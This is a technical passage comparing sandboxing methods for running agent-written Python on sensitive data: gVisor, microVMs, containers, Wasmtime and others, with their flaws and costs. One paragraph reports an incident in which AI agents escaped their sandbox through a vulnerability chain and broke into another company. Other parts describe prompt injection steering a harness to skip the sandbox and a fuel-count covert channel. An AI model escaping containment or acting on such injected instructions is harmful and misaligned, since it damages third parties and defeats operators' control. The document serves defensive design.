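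*WeightBench* (2026), a test of how well agents can edit a model's internal numbers, uses stricter settings. Agents can write only to one working directory and can't start compilers or other languages' interpreters.

### Landlock and seccomp without namespaces

Namespaces are useful but not essential. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox for developers' machines that relies on Landlock and seccomp and needs neither administrator rights nor control groups. Sandlock applies the Landlock rules to a new process and then installs the seccomp filter. The process waits for a supervisor outside the sandbox to attach to the filter before starting the program. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and does not start on older kernels, where it could enforce only a weaker policy.

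The supervisor handles decisions that a fixed rule can't make, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular address. But if it approves the address and lets the call continue, the kernel reads the address again, and another thread may have changed it in between. Sandlock avoids this by copying the address, checking the copy and making the connection itself.

In ten checks by its developers, Sandlock allowed or blocked each action as its rules required. This shows that the rules work in simple cases, but not that they withstand an attack. Sandlock counts the memory a program requests instead of having the kernel limit what it uses through control groups. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that control groups are stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust memory.

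Sandlock can start Python once and then copy the process, which would help the support company if it wanted to run a script separately on each customer's complaints and count the results in trusted code. Copying produced about 1,900 restricted workers per second on a six-core computer. At that rate, starting a worker for each of 1.1 million customers would take about ten minutes, plus the time each worker needs for its task. The copying has to happen before Python loads any records, because every worker inherits what is already in memory.

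Sandlock can also use a pipe to connect stages that have different restrictions. For example, one stage can read private files without network access, and the next can use the network but not read the files. The first stage can still write private data into the pipe, so this setup needs a check on what passes through it.

### Seatbelt on macOS

The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt, which the kernel enforces. The `sandbox-exec` command starts a program with a profile that lists the files, network connections and other operations it may use. The script runs with the Mac's ordinary file tree instead of a new one, and the kernel blocks access to any path the profile doesn't allow. Apple has deprecated the command, but coding agents still use it.

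### Containers

A *container* combines a process sandbox with an image, a packaged file tree that holds a program and its libraries. Docker, the best-known container software, uses namespaces, reduced capabilities, a seccomp filter and control groups. The main benefit for the support company is a fixed set of Python libraries that it can copy to any server.

Containers need careful settings too. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026), which compares several ways to isolate agents, notes that sharing directories with a container or granting it extra capabilities can expose the host. Docker and Podman can both run without administrator rights on the host, but their containers still share the host's kernel.

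### The shared kernel

When a script in a process sandbox or an ordinary container reads a file, the host's kernel performs the read with full privileges. If the kernel code that does this has a memory error, a hostile script may be able to take control of the kernel. The namespaces, Landlock rules, seccomp filter and read-only setting then all fail. A seccomp filter reduces how much kernel code a script can reach, but a filter for Python permits so many system calls that a lot of that code is still reachable.

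Flaws of this kind appear regularly, both in the kernel and in the software that starts containers:

- In January 2024, the developers of runc, the program that Docker normally uses to start containers, fixed a flaw that left a directory on the host open to processes in a container.
- In early 2024, kernel developers fixed a memory error in the code that filters network packets. Ordinary users could reach that code through user namespaces.
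- In November 2025, runc's developers fixed three flaws in how it sets up mounts, through which a malicious container could write to sensitive kernel files on the host.

The company therefore needs a way to install updates quickly. A kernel update usually requires a restart, so the company must also be able to move running sessions to another server or end them.

The agent itself may find such flaws. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox by finding and exploiting a chain of vulnerabilities, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The support company's agent has an easier task and less reason to look for a way out, but instructions planted by an outsider could give it a reason.

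Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats Sandlock addresses. They recommend a small virtual machine when several customers share a machine and some may be hostile.

### gVisor, a kernel that runs as a program

Google's gVisor answers a script's system calls in a separate program called the Sentry. The Sentry does the work of a Linux kernel but runs as an ordinary process, without the real kernel's privileges. When a script opens a file, the following happens:

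1. gVisor intercepts the system call and passes it to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry looks up the path in its own record of the file tree and checks the script's permissions.
3. If it needs something from the host, such as data on a disk, it makes a system call of its own or asks a helper process.
4. The Sentry returns the result to the script.

A seccomp filter limits gVisor's Sentry to a small set of host system calls. People often give the number as 68, but it varies with the version and settings, so a data owner who relies on it should check the filter in the installed version. To take over the host, an attacker would normally have to gain control of the Sentry and then exploit a second flaw in the part of the host kernel that those calls can reach.

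In 2021, OpenAI had to run short programs written by its Codex model to see whether they worked, and it chose gVisor to isolate them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that a malicious program in an ordinary Docker container could compromise the host. OpenAI also added firewall rules outside gVisor to protect neighbouring machines.

A substitute kernel may behave differently from Linux, and some programs then fail. The largest recent test comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) compares gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 programming tasks. In ordinary containers, 86.78 percent of the tasks passed. In gVisor, 85.18 percent passed at first, and 86.91 percent passed after Tencent's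 engineers fixed the problems they found.

The result shows that gVisor can run a wide range of software about as well as an ordinary container. Its overall lead of 0.13 points doesn't mean that it is more reliable than Linux, because gVisor was 1.5 points ahead on one set of 2,438 tasks, presumably because some tests pass or fail by chance. Tencent's engineers wrote the report for gVisor's own website, but it also lists what went wrong.

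In one case, a small difference in a system call made tmux, a program for managing terminal sessions, use 96.6 percent of a processor core while doing nothing useful. In another, gVisor lacked a call for copying data between files. Many of the other failures were not caused by gVisor. One build tool sometimes deleted a directory while still writing to it, and gVisor's slower system calls made this more likely.

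Data-analysis scripts use different libraries from programming tasks, so the support company should run its own scripts both ways. Tan and colleagues warn that the number of processors reported to a program can differ from its quota, which affects data libraries that start one thread per core.

gVisor slows down system calls but not ordinary computing, which runs directly on the processor. A script that reads a few large Parquet files in batches makes relatively few calls for each gigabyte. One that opens 100,000 small attachments makes many more and will probably slow down noticeably.

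### MicroVMs

A *microVM* is a virtual machine that includes little beyond what a short task needs. AWS developed the best-known example, Firecracker, and uses it for Lambda and Fargate, which run customers' code. Prasakis reports that commercial sandbox services for AI agents, including E2B, also use microVMs.

Inside the microVM, a complete Linux kernel, called the *guest kernel*, handles the script's system calls. The processor's virtualisation features separate the guest's memory from the host's. When the script reads the snapshot, the guest kernel sends a request to a virtual disk. Firecracker, running as a restricted process on the host, receives the request and reads the data from the disk image.

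A script that takes over the guest kernel controls only the microVM. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in Firecracker, in KVM (the part of Linux that runs virtual machines) or in the processor. Ordinary virtual machines imitate many hardware devices, and each one adds code that an attacker can probe. Firecracker provides only a few devices, mainly a disk, a network card and a channel to the host. The support company can leave out the network card.

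MicroVMs are harder to install on rented servers. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary cloud virtual machines, whereas they say microVMs need a whole physical server. Some cloud companies allow virtual machines to run inside other virtual machines, though usually somewhat more slowly.

### Larger virtual machines and separate computers

A full virtual machine can run a normal operating system with its usual tools. Nagashima built one for coding agents, which have full administrator rights inside it but none on the host. He shares no host directories or devices with the virtual machine, because each would give a hostile guest another way to attack the host.

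He also lists the risks that remain, and most of them apply to microVMs as well:

- An agent with administrator rights can switch off a firewall inside the virtual machine, so the host has to enforce network rules.
- Disk images that grow as the guest writes can fill the host's storage.
- A hostile guest can falsify its own logs. The support company should keep its records of scripts and outputs in the runner.
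- Deleting the virtual machine doesn't cancel access tokens that someone has already stolen from it.

Running scripts on a separate physical computer removes the possibility of escape from a guest to a host. The support company could reserve an old server for scripts and copy each day's snapshot onto it. It would then need a way to restore the server from outside after an attack. A separate computer also would not stop a script from using the network or printing records.

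### Startup times

Starting a process sandbox takes a few milliseconds. Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds of startup time on a computer with a laptop processor. A Docker container took roughly a quarter of a second from start to finish, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. Their paper also lists startup times for gVisor, Firecracker and bubblewrap, but without a source, so those figures are a poor basis for a decision.

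Booting Linux in a virtual machine takes much longer, but the host can boot it once, save its memory and processor state as a *memory snapshot*, and restore the snapshot for each new script. *Nanvix* (2026), a paper on an experimental operating system for short tasks, compares several methods using 1,000 starts of each. Firecracker took about a hundred times as long as Nanvix when it booted Linux, but about the same time when it restored a snapshot. gVisor took 6 to 11 times as long as Nanvix, so a restored microVM can start faster than a gVisor container.

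Differences in startup time matter less as tasks get longer. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a hosted sandbox service, containers and ordinary cloud virtual machines. The cloud virtual machines took more than 100 times as long as the hosted service on the lightest tasks, but only about 1.9 times as long on heavier, longer-running tasks.

A quarter of a second for each of the support company's 200 scripts adds 50 seconds to a session that may last hours. Loading Python's data libraries can take longer than a quarter of a second per script. *Readie* (2026) reduces this delay by saving memory snapshots with the libraries already loaded. In a test with 15,000 scripts, it shortened both startup and total time. Readie isolates scripts with containers, but the same method works with microVMs.

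Memory snapshots need two precautions when the data is sensitive. First, the company must save the snapshot before any customer records enter memory and restore that clean copy for every script, or one script could read data left behind by another. Second, a program that creates customer codes or adds privacy noise must get new random data after each restore, because two machines restored from the same snapshot may otherwise produce the same "random" numbers. Repeated numbers would be harmless for most scripts.

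### Memory and running speed

A container adds little overhead to a process that is already running. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on running agents across different machines, compares the same program running inside and outside Docker on one kernel. Docker added 0.026 to 1.187 milliseconds to a typical request, depending on the size and number of requests, and made no clear difference to memory use.

Wang and Zheng found a larger slowdown with Redis, a database that answers very small requests over a network. Redis handled about 76 percent as many requests in Docker as on the bare machine, and roughly the same number in Sandlock as on the bare machine. The slowdown in Docker is probably due to its virtual network, so it is weak evidence about scripts that have no network and spend their time reading files.

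Virtual machines need more memory because each has its own kernel and file cache, and the host may cache the same blocks again. If a script may use 4 GB, its virtual machine needs somewhat more, so a server that runs ten scripts at once should have well over 40 GB. The company can save some memory by turning off host caching for the snapshot's disk image.

### How AI companies isolate code in their products

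Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation in each of its three main agent products. OpenAI and Google use some of the same components in their coding agents.

| Product | Where the code runs | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor |
| Claude Code | The developer's computer | Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, if the user turns the sandbox on |
| Claude Cowork | The office worker's computer | A full virtual machine |
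| OpenAI's Codex | The developer's computer | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, restricted process rights on Windows |
| Google's Gemini CLI | The developer's computer | Several options on Linux, including bubblewrap and gVisor; Seatbelt on macOS; restricted process rights on Windows |

The chat service claude.ai is closest to the support company's system. Each session gets a temporary file system on Anthropic's servers, and no code runs on the user's computer. The sandbox mainly has to protect the servers and isolate customers from one another. Before launch, most of the security work went into the network settings, logins and control software around gVisor, because well-resourced attackers had already tested gVisor itself for years.

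Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every write, command and network connection. Adding a process sandbox reduced these requests by 84 percent, because the agent can work freely inside it. But a trusted process outside the sandbox still decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic warns that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user could get that process to run a command without the sandbox. The support company's runner should have no option to run commands outside its sandbox.

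Claude Code also had flaws in the steps before the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three cases in which code ran before the user agreed to trust a project folder. In the simplest, Claude Code read a settings file from the folder during startup and ran a command that an attacker had put in the file. A runner that loads settings from the scratch directory or the snapshot would have the same problem.

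The entries for Codex and Gemini CLI come from *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. Codex includes its own copy of bubblewrap and keeps an older Landlock-only sandbox for machines where it can't use bubblewrap. Although sandboxes are available, only 26 of the 68 coding-agent users in a survey by Prasakis ran their agents in one, and 21 of the 35 who had never used one said they had never considered it. The survey was small and informal. A third of the 68 users worked in security, so sandbox use is probably lower among developers in general.

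Claude Cowork has a stronger boundary because office workers can't be expected to judge whether a command is safe. It runs a virtual machine on Apple's or Microsoft's virtualization system and keeps passwords outside the virtual machine. The agent's control loop originally ran inside too, but Anthropic moved it out because any failure of the virtual machine made the whole product unusable, and the agent couldn't help diagnose the fault. The code the agent writes still runs inside, as in the support company's design.

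The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from companies' security software, which could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. If a support company moves its scripts into microVMs, its security team will probably object to the same loss of visibility. The company can partly address that objection with the runner's log of every script, exit code and output.

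## Running scripts in WebAssembly

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a portable instruction format whose programs can't make system calls. Unlike a script in a microVM, a Wasm program has no kernel of its own. It can compute, use its own memory and call *host functions*, which the host supplies to let it act outside that memory. The support company would therefore not need to filter hundreds of system calls, but it would have to trust a compiler and the host functions, and many Python data libraries would not work.

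A program called a *runtime* compiles and runs Wasm. Browsers have one built in. On servers, a common choice is Wasmtime. It comes from the Bytecode Alliance, whose members include Mozilla and Akamai.

### How the isolation works

This small Wasm program, or *module*, gets one byte from the host and stores it at position 100 in its memory:

```wat
(module
  (import "host" "next_byte" (func $next_byte (result i32)))
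  (memory 1 16384)
  (func (export "store_one")
    i32.const 100
    call $next_byte
    i32.store8))
```

The import line names the only thing outside the module that it can use. If the host doesn't supply `next_byte`, the module won't start.

Before running a module, the runtime *validates* it by checking that every instruction receives the right number and type of values. The `i32.store8` instruction needs a position and a value, so the runtime would reject the whole module if the line that supplies the 100 were missing. After validation, the runtime normally compiles the module into the processor's own instructions.

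A module can branch only to fixed points in the current function or call a whole function. When a program chooses which function to call while running, the runtime checks that the function exists and has the expected type. If not, the program *traps*, meaning that the runtime stops it with an error. According to Wasmtime's *Security*, return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue after a function ends, are stored outside the module's memory. This prevents a classic attack on C programs that overwrites a return address.

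The module's memory is a single block called *linear memory*, with positions numbered from zero. The example's `(memory` line sets its size in pages of 64 KiB, from one page up to 1 GiB. Position 100 is a place in this block, not an address on the machine, so the module cannot refer to the runner's memory.

The runtime still has to catch positions past the end of the block. It could compare every position with the block's size, but this takes time. For 32-bit memory, a runtime can instead reserve a large range of addresses after the block and leave it empty. An instruction adds a 32-bit position to a fixed 32-bit offset, so it can reach at most 8 GiB from the start. The small runtime ClojureWasm leaves slightly more than 4 GiB empty for this reason. If the program touches the empty range, the processor raises a fault and the runtime turns it into a trap.

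These reserved addresses count towards the `RLIMIT_AS` limit on address space, so Wasmtime may be unable to start a module if the runner sets that limit to 4 GB. A control group's memory limit avoids this problem because it doesn't count reserved addresses that aren't in use.

Bounds checks protect the host from the module, but they don't protect parts of the module from each other. According to the WebAssembly project's security documentation, a write to one object in linear memory can still overwrite neighbouring data. If a C library inside the module has a bug that allows this, a malicious file might corrupt Python's variables and change an answer. It might even let an attacker control the interpreter, though the attacker could use only the host functions the interpreter already had.

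### Reading one file through WASI

The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of host functions for files, clocks, random numbers and similar services. A program gets access to a directory only if the host opens it beforehand. In Wasmtime's Rust library, the runner can grant read-only access to the snapshot like this:

```rust
builder.preopened_dir("/sandbox/data", "/data",
                      DirPerms::READ, FilePerms::READ)?;
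```

Suppose a script then opens `/data/tickets.parquet`:

1. The C library inside the module finds that `/data` matches the directory the host opened, which has the number 3.
2. It calls the host function `path_open` with that number, the position of the text `tickets.parquet` in linear memory, and a request to read.
3. Wasmtime checks that the text lies inside linear memory and copies it out.
4. Wasmtime compares the request with the directory's permissions and rejects paths that lead outside the directory.
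5. Wasmtime makes an ordinary system call to open the file. The host's kernel checks whether the runtime's process may read it.
6. Wasmtime keeps the real file handle and gives the module a number for it, such as 4.
7. When the script reads from number 4, Wasmtime reads from the file and copies the bytes into linear memory.

Wasmtime makes system calls on behalf of the script, which never makes them itself. Ordinary code in the runtime enforces the read-only rule in step 4, and this enforcement failed twice in 2026.

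GitLab's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) describes the first failure. A program could open a file for reading and also ask to truncate it, which empties the file. Wasmtime allowed this because it did not treat truncation as writing. The flaw affected only hosts that made files read-only but allowed changes to the directory, and one added line fixed it. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) gave users a day's notice of the fixed release through a mailing list, so a company that runs Wasmtime should subscribe to that list.

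The second failure involved a hard link, which gives an existing file another name. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime-Wasi package*, a program could link a read-only file into a directory where it was allowed to write, then overwrite the file under its new name. The support company's scripts have both kinds of directory, the read-only snapshot and the writable scratch space. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0188* (2026) dates the advisory to 24 June and rates its severity as medium.

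A read-only mount would have stopped both attacks. The kernel blocks truncating files on such a mount and creating hard links from one mount to another. The company should therefore keep the mount even if WASI also makes the directory read-only. The mount is essential if the company uses Wasmtime's command-line program, which always grants full file permissions in every directory it opens.

### Python inside Wasm

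To run a Python script in WebAssembly, the company needs the Python interpreter compiled as a Wasm module, which then reads the script as text. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, an essay comparing sandboxing technologies, called Wasm not yet viable for arbitrary code because someone has to compile the interpreter and all its C extensions first. Willison objected on Hacker News that people have already compiled the interpreter.

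Willison named two versions of Python that run in WebAssembly. Pyodide is a build of CPython, the standard Python interpreter, for browsers and other JavaScript environments. The other is CPython's own build for WASI, which CPython's developers support as a second-tier platform. Both can run a script that uses only Python's standard language features, so Willison is right about the interpreter. The essay's point about extensions still matters for data analysis, because libraries such as pandas and pyarrow contain a lot of compiled code.

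| | Pyodide | CPython for WASI |
|---|---|---|
| Host it needs | A JavaScript engine | A Wasm runtime such as Wasmtime |
| Data libraries | Many ready-made, including NumPy and pandas | Few; the company must usually compile them into the interpreter |
| Threads | Not in the normal build | Not in the normal build |
| Starting other programs | No | No |
| Main extra risk | Python can call JavaScript | The company maintains its own build |

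Before choosing Pyodide, the company should check that the release it wants includes a library for reading Parquet. The company also has to restrict the JavaScript environment, because Pyodide lets Python code import JavaScript objects. If the runner starts Pyodide in Node, a JavaScript runtime for servers, those objects can include functions that use the network. Wasm would still confine the interpreter's memory accesses, but the script could escape the sandbox by calling a function that the host exposed unintentionally.

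*A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (Cardoso, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has described using Pyodide to run model-written Python in the user's browser. This keeps the code off the company's servers and works well for drawing a chart from a small table. But using it for the support records would mean sending the data to every analyst's computer.

The missing features also remove some risks, such as fork bombs, because a script can't start processes. But the four-thread checksum script from the discussion of CPU time would fail with an error, and a data library that normally uses eight cores would run on one.

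### Fitting a 40 GB table into 4 GiB

With 32-bit addresses, linear memory can't exceed 4 GiB. The interpreter, its libraries, the script's variables and any data the script has loaded must all fit within that limit.

Version 3.0 of the Wasm standard, published in September 2025, allows larger memories by including 64-bit memory, which Wasmtime supports. But the usual Python builds still use 32 bits, so the company would have to recompile the interpreter and every library. A runtime also can't reserve the whole range that a 64-bit address could reach, so it normally has to check addresses explicitly, which slows memory access. Even with 64-bit memory, the company's scripts couldn't load a 40 GB table, because their memory budget is 4 GB.

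The script therefore has to read the table in pieces or ask the host to do part of the work. The repeat-complaint script in the section on budgets would fit, but it needs pyarrow inside the module. If pyarrow isn't available there, the runner can read the Parquet files itself and supply a host function:

```python
ALLOWED = {"customer", "product", "opened_on"}

def next_batch(columns, max_rows):
    if not columns or not set(columns) <= ALLOWED:
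        raise PermissionError("column not available")
    if not 1 <= max_rows <= 10_000:
        raise ValueError("ask for 1 to 10,000 rows")
    return reader.read(columns, max_rows)
```

Here `reader` is the runner's own Parquet reader, open on one snapshot. The script can't name a file, and it can't read the complaint text because that column isn't on the list. A file mount can't restrict access by column, since a script allowed to read a Parquet file can read all its columns.

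A broader function could accept SQL and run it in DuckDB on the host. It would be faster for large joins, and agents write SQL well, but it would also expose all of DuckDB to the script, including the functions that read other files. DuckDB's settings and the memory limits would then matter as much as if the agent had sent its SQL straight to DuckDB, because Wasm would protect the host only from the Python around the query.

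Cardoso treats the list of host functions as the real security boundary, and warns that a function that runs any command the script supplies amounts to a shell. A reviewer has to ask what a hostile script could do by calling each function with any arguments, in any order and any number of times.

Passing data between the script and the host is also easy to get wrong. A module passes text as a position and a length, and the host must check that the whole range lies in linear memory. One Wasmtime flaw from April 2026 occurred when the host returned a string to the module. The host had the module set aside space, then wrote to the position it received without checking it. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package*, a module could make the host write as far as 4 GiB from the start of linear memory. The company should use a library's tested functions for such transfers instead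 of writing its own.

### Fuel and epochs

Wasmtime has two ways to stop a program that runs too long, *fuel* and *epochs*. With fuel, the runner gives a program a number of units. Most instructions use one unit, and the program traps when it has none left. With epochs, the runner sets a deadline on a counter, and a timer outside the program increases the counter at regular intervals. The compiled program checks the counter as it runs and traps after the deadline.

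| | Fuel | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Instructions | Ticks of a timer |
| Where the program stops | The same place each time, with the same inputs | A place that varies with the machine's speed and load |
| Slowdown | More than epochs | About 10 percent |
| Best use | Repeatable tests, fair charging | Ordinary time limits |

The 10 percent figure comes from Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*, which doesn't name the programs used to measure it. With either method, the runtime can pause the program instead of ending it, so another script can run.

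A program uses the same amount of fuel on every run only if it does the same work each time. According to the documentation for Crabbox, a tool that uses Wasmtime's fuel count, the processor model and the load on the machine don't affect the count, but files, clocks and random values can. Crabbox therefore gives its programs a fixed stream of random bytes, a scripted clock and no directories. Python uses random numbers to arrange text in sets, so without the fixed bytes the same script can process items in a different order on each run. Memory can also cause differences. A request for more may succeed on an idle machine and fail on a busy one, so Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* recommends allocating the maximum before the program starts.

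To set a fuel budget, the support company can measure a typical script on a small sample. Suppose an empty script uses 200 million units, all for starting Python, and a script that reads 10,000 records uses 250 million:

- The records cost 50 million units, or 5,000 each.
- All 2,000,000 records would cost 10 billion, and the startup brings the total to 10.2 billion.
- With a margin of half, the budget is 15.3 billion.

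If the server processes 500 million units per second, the script takes about 20 seconds, and the budget would last about 31. Multiplying the whole 250 million by 200 would have given 50 billion units, five times too much, because the 250 million includes Python's startup, which happens only once.

If the runner limits what scripts can return, it shouldn't tell the agent how much fuel a script used, because a script can encode data in that number by choosing how many times to repeat a loop. A fuel count between zero and 15.3 billion can carry up to about 33 bits, far more than a run time in whole seconds.

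### What fuel and epochs can't stop

Fuel and epoch deadlines both work by adding checks to the compiled Wasm code. These checks don't run while a host function is running, so a query that takes ten minutes on the host uses no fuel. If an epoch deadline passes during the query, the program traps only after the function returns.

Even `time.sleep(60)` behaves this way, since a Wasm program has to call a host function to sleep. Every host function that can wait or compute for long therefore needs its own time limit. The runner should also keep its 90-second timer outside the runtime's process, so it can kill the process if everything else fails.

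Compilation is another gap if the agent may submit its own Wasm modules. Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* counts an endless loop that escapes the fuel mechanism as a security flaw, but not a module that makes the compiler run forever. For Python scripts, the company avoids this problem by compiling the interpreter once and reusing the compiled module.

Wasmtime can also limit how far linear memory grows. In Rust, the runner sets the limit in bytes:

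```rust
let limits = StoreLimitsBuilder::new()
    .memory_size(2 << 30)   // 2 GiB
    .build();
```

The runner then attaches these limits to the program's store, the object that holds its state. They don't cover memory that the host allocates while serving the program. In 2026 Wasmtime's developers disclosed that a program could use WASI calls to make the host allocate arbitrarily large amounts of memory. The control group from the section on budgets would have contained this, because it counts the runtime's memory as well as the script's.

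### What the data owner has to trust

The claim that a script can't harm the host now rests on a trusted computing base that includes the compiler that turns Wasm into processor instructions, the rest of the runtime, and every host function. The kernel is still part of that base, but a script can reach it only through the host functions.

Running Python this way offers some protection from compiler bugs. Exploiting one usually requires a module with a particular pattern of instructions. A Python script can't write Wasm instructions, at least under WASI, so a hostile agent would first have to find a flaw in the interpreter and then use the instructions already in the interpreter's module. An agent that submits its own modules can choose any valid pattern. A Pyodide script may be able to do the same through JavaScript, which can compile new modules.

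Running Wasmtime in a separate process under bubblewrap adds a few milliseconds and leaves very little for an escaped script to steal. Wasmtime is a library, so it can also be loaded into the runner itself, but an escaped script would then be inside the process that holds the database password and controls what the agent sees. A crash would also end every other script in that process.

The runner also has to remove terminal escape sequences from the script's output before a developer reads the logs. These character sequences can control a terminal and, on some terminals, run commands. Wasmtime makes them harmless only when its output goes directly to a terminal, and a runner usually collects output through a pipe instead.

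### The claim that Wasm is mathematically secure

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a system that checks the actions of financial agents by formal proof and runs their code in Wasm. Citing a blog post, the paper describes Wasm as a "mathematically secure sandbox" in which no one can take over a program's control flow. It also says, without citing that post, that a malicious program stays trapped there permanently.

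*Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (Conrad Watt, 2018) gives a computer-checked proof that Wasm's type system is sound, meaning that a validated program can't do anything the language's rules don't allow. The proof covers the language as the standard defines it, but not the compiler that turns a script into machine code, and a bug there could let a hostile script break those rules.

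In April 2026 the Wasmtime team published 12 security advisories on one day, three times as many as in all of 2025. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the team had spent three weeks searching the code with language models, which found 11 of the 12 flaws. Two of the 12 were critical sandbox escapes. The table below lists some of the 2026 flaws that matter most for running scripts on data.

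| Flaw | What a script could do | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong address in the default compiler | Read and write the host's memory | Some configurations on ARM processors |
| Wrong assumption in Winch, a faster but simpler compiler | Access the host's memory | Hosts that had chosen Winch |
| Incomplete reset of reused memory | Read data left by an earlier program | Some configurations that reuse memory |
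| Truncation not treated as writing | Empty a read-only file | Hosts that allowed changes to the directory |
| Hard links and renames | Overwrite a read-only file | Hosts that also granted a writable directory |
| Trailing slashes in paths or links | Get outside the permitted directory | Hosts without the patched versions |

According to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, the bounds check failed in the first flaw because the compiler calculated the same address in two ways, checked one result and then used the other. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) rates the last flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. That flaw let the script reach other directories, so mounting the snapshot read-only wouldn't have been enough. A process sandbox that hides those directories would have contained it.

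Neither critical escape affected the default compiler on ordinary Intel and AMD servers, but that combination has had other escapes. In 2023 the compiler could calculate addresses up to 32 GiB from the start of linear memory, while the protected range covered about 6 GiB. A 2024 flaw directly contradicts the claim about control flow. Under a rare sequence of events in several threads, the runtime could lose track of function types, and its checks on calls would no longer hold.

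Most of the flaws behind the 2026 jump in advisories had been in Wasmtime for some time, so the jump doesn't mean that Wasmtime got worse that year. The team found no new flaws in the third week of its search. But attackers can run the same kind of search, so a company that uses Wasmtime needs to install updates within days. The advisories are a good reason not to rely on Wasm as the only layer around hostile code. They are much weaker evidence that Wasm is less safe than the alternatives, since nobody has searched all of them equally hard.

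### Verified compilers

Before the April search began, researchers had mathematically verified the rules that Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler, uses to turn Wasm operations into processor instructions. The critical ARM bug was in those rules. A developer had introduced it in version 32, and nobody had updated the proof's model to match the change. When the team updated the model, the verification found the same bug.

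The method therefore works, but only on the code it checks. The Bytecode Alliance plans to run the verification automatically on every change to the rules. It also found that it wasn't running continuous automated tests with random inputs on ARM, because the service it relies on doesn't offer ARM processors.

Proofs can cover more of the path to machine code. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) presents vWasm, a compiler with a computer-checked proof that its output stays inside the sandbox. Such a proof would rule out the kind of bug in the first row of the table, but it wouldn't have prevented the three file-access flaws, which were in host functions.

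### Reading memory through the processor

A program can sometimes learn the contents of memory it isn't allowed to read. Modern processors predict the outcome of a check and continue before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, they discard the results, but the data they accessed remains in the processor's cache. A program can work out what that data was by timing its own memory accesses. These attacks, known as the *Spectre* family, matter for Wasm because several programs and the runtime can share one process, with no hardware boundary between their memories.

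Wasmtime protects against wrong guesses by the processor when a program looks up a function in a table or chooses among several branches. It also protects explicit bounds checks on memory when it uses them. When it uses guard regions instead, there is normally no bounds check whose result the processor could guess. Wasmtime's documentation describes these protections as basic and says more are expected.

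*Spectre is here to stay* (McIlroy et al., 2019), written by engineers who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine, concludes that a programming language alone can't keep data secret within one process on current hardware, and that software fixes slow programs down and are incomplete. Browsers responded to Spectre by putting different websites into separate processes.

The support company can do the same by giving each script its own process and keeping passwords and other customers' data out of it. The script is already allowed to read everything else there, so a Spectre attack within the process would gain it nothing. The company can also give the script a coarse clock, which makes precise timing harder. Data can still leak between separate processes, since they may share a processor core, but the operating system and processor provide some protection between them.

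### Speed and startup

Compiled Wasm usually runs somewhat slower than native code. Jangda, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Not So Fast*, compiled a standard set of processor benchmarks to Wasm and found average slowdowns of 45 percent in Firefox and 55 percent in Chrome. These figures are only a rough guide, because compilers have changed since then and server runtimes differ from browsers.

If a script takes 40 seconds natively, a 55 percent slowdown makes it 62, and epoch checks bring it to about 68, which still fits within 90 seconds. A script that relied on four cores might not fit, because the usual builds have only one thread. Data scripts also spend much of their time in native libraries that use special instructions to process many values at once, and a Wasm build may lack some of those instructions. The company should time its own scripts before it decides. If a host function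 does the heavy reading and filtering at native speed, the slowdown affects only the Python that remains.

A compiled module can start in microseconds to milliseconds, according to Cardoso. This figure leaves out the time Python takes to initialize and load libraries after the module starts. The company can run that setup once, save the linear memory and start each script from the saved copy. This requires the same precautions about customer records and random numbers as microVM snapshots.

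### Isolates, small interpreters and Hyperlight

V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, can divide one process into *isolates*, each with its own variables and memory. Cloudflare runs customers' programs in isolates. Its Code Mode presents an AI agent's tools as functions in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. The agent writes a program that calls these functions, and Cloudflare runs the program in a new isolate without general network access. Passwords stay outside the isolate, in the code that implements the functions.

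Isolates start within milliseconds and use little memory, but they run only JavaScript and Wasm. An engine flaw can break the isolation, so production systems add process sandboxes and defences against timing attacks, according to Cardoso. For the support company, an isolate would suit scripts that call a query function and combine the results, but it would be poorly suited to heavy analysis with Python libraries.

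Monty, from the software company Pydantic, is a small interpreter written for model-generated Python. It has no built-in access to files or the network, so a script can reach them only through functions the developer supplies. Monty starts in microseconds, but it supports only part of Python and can't load pandas or pyarrow. It has also been exposed to attacks for far less time than V8 or Wasmtime, so it should still run inside a process sandbox.

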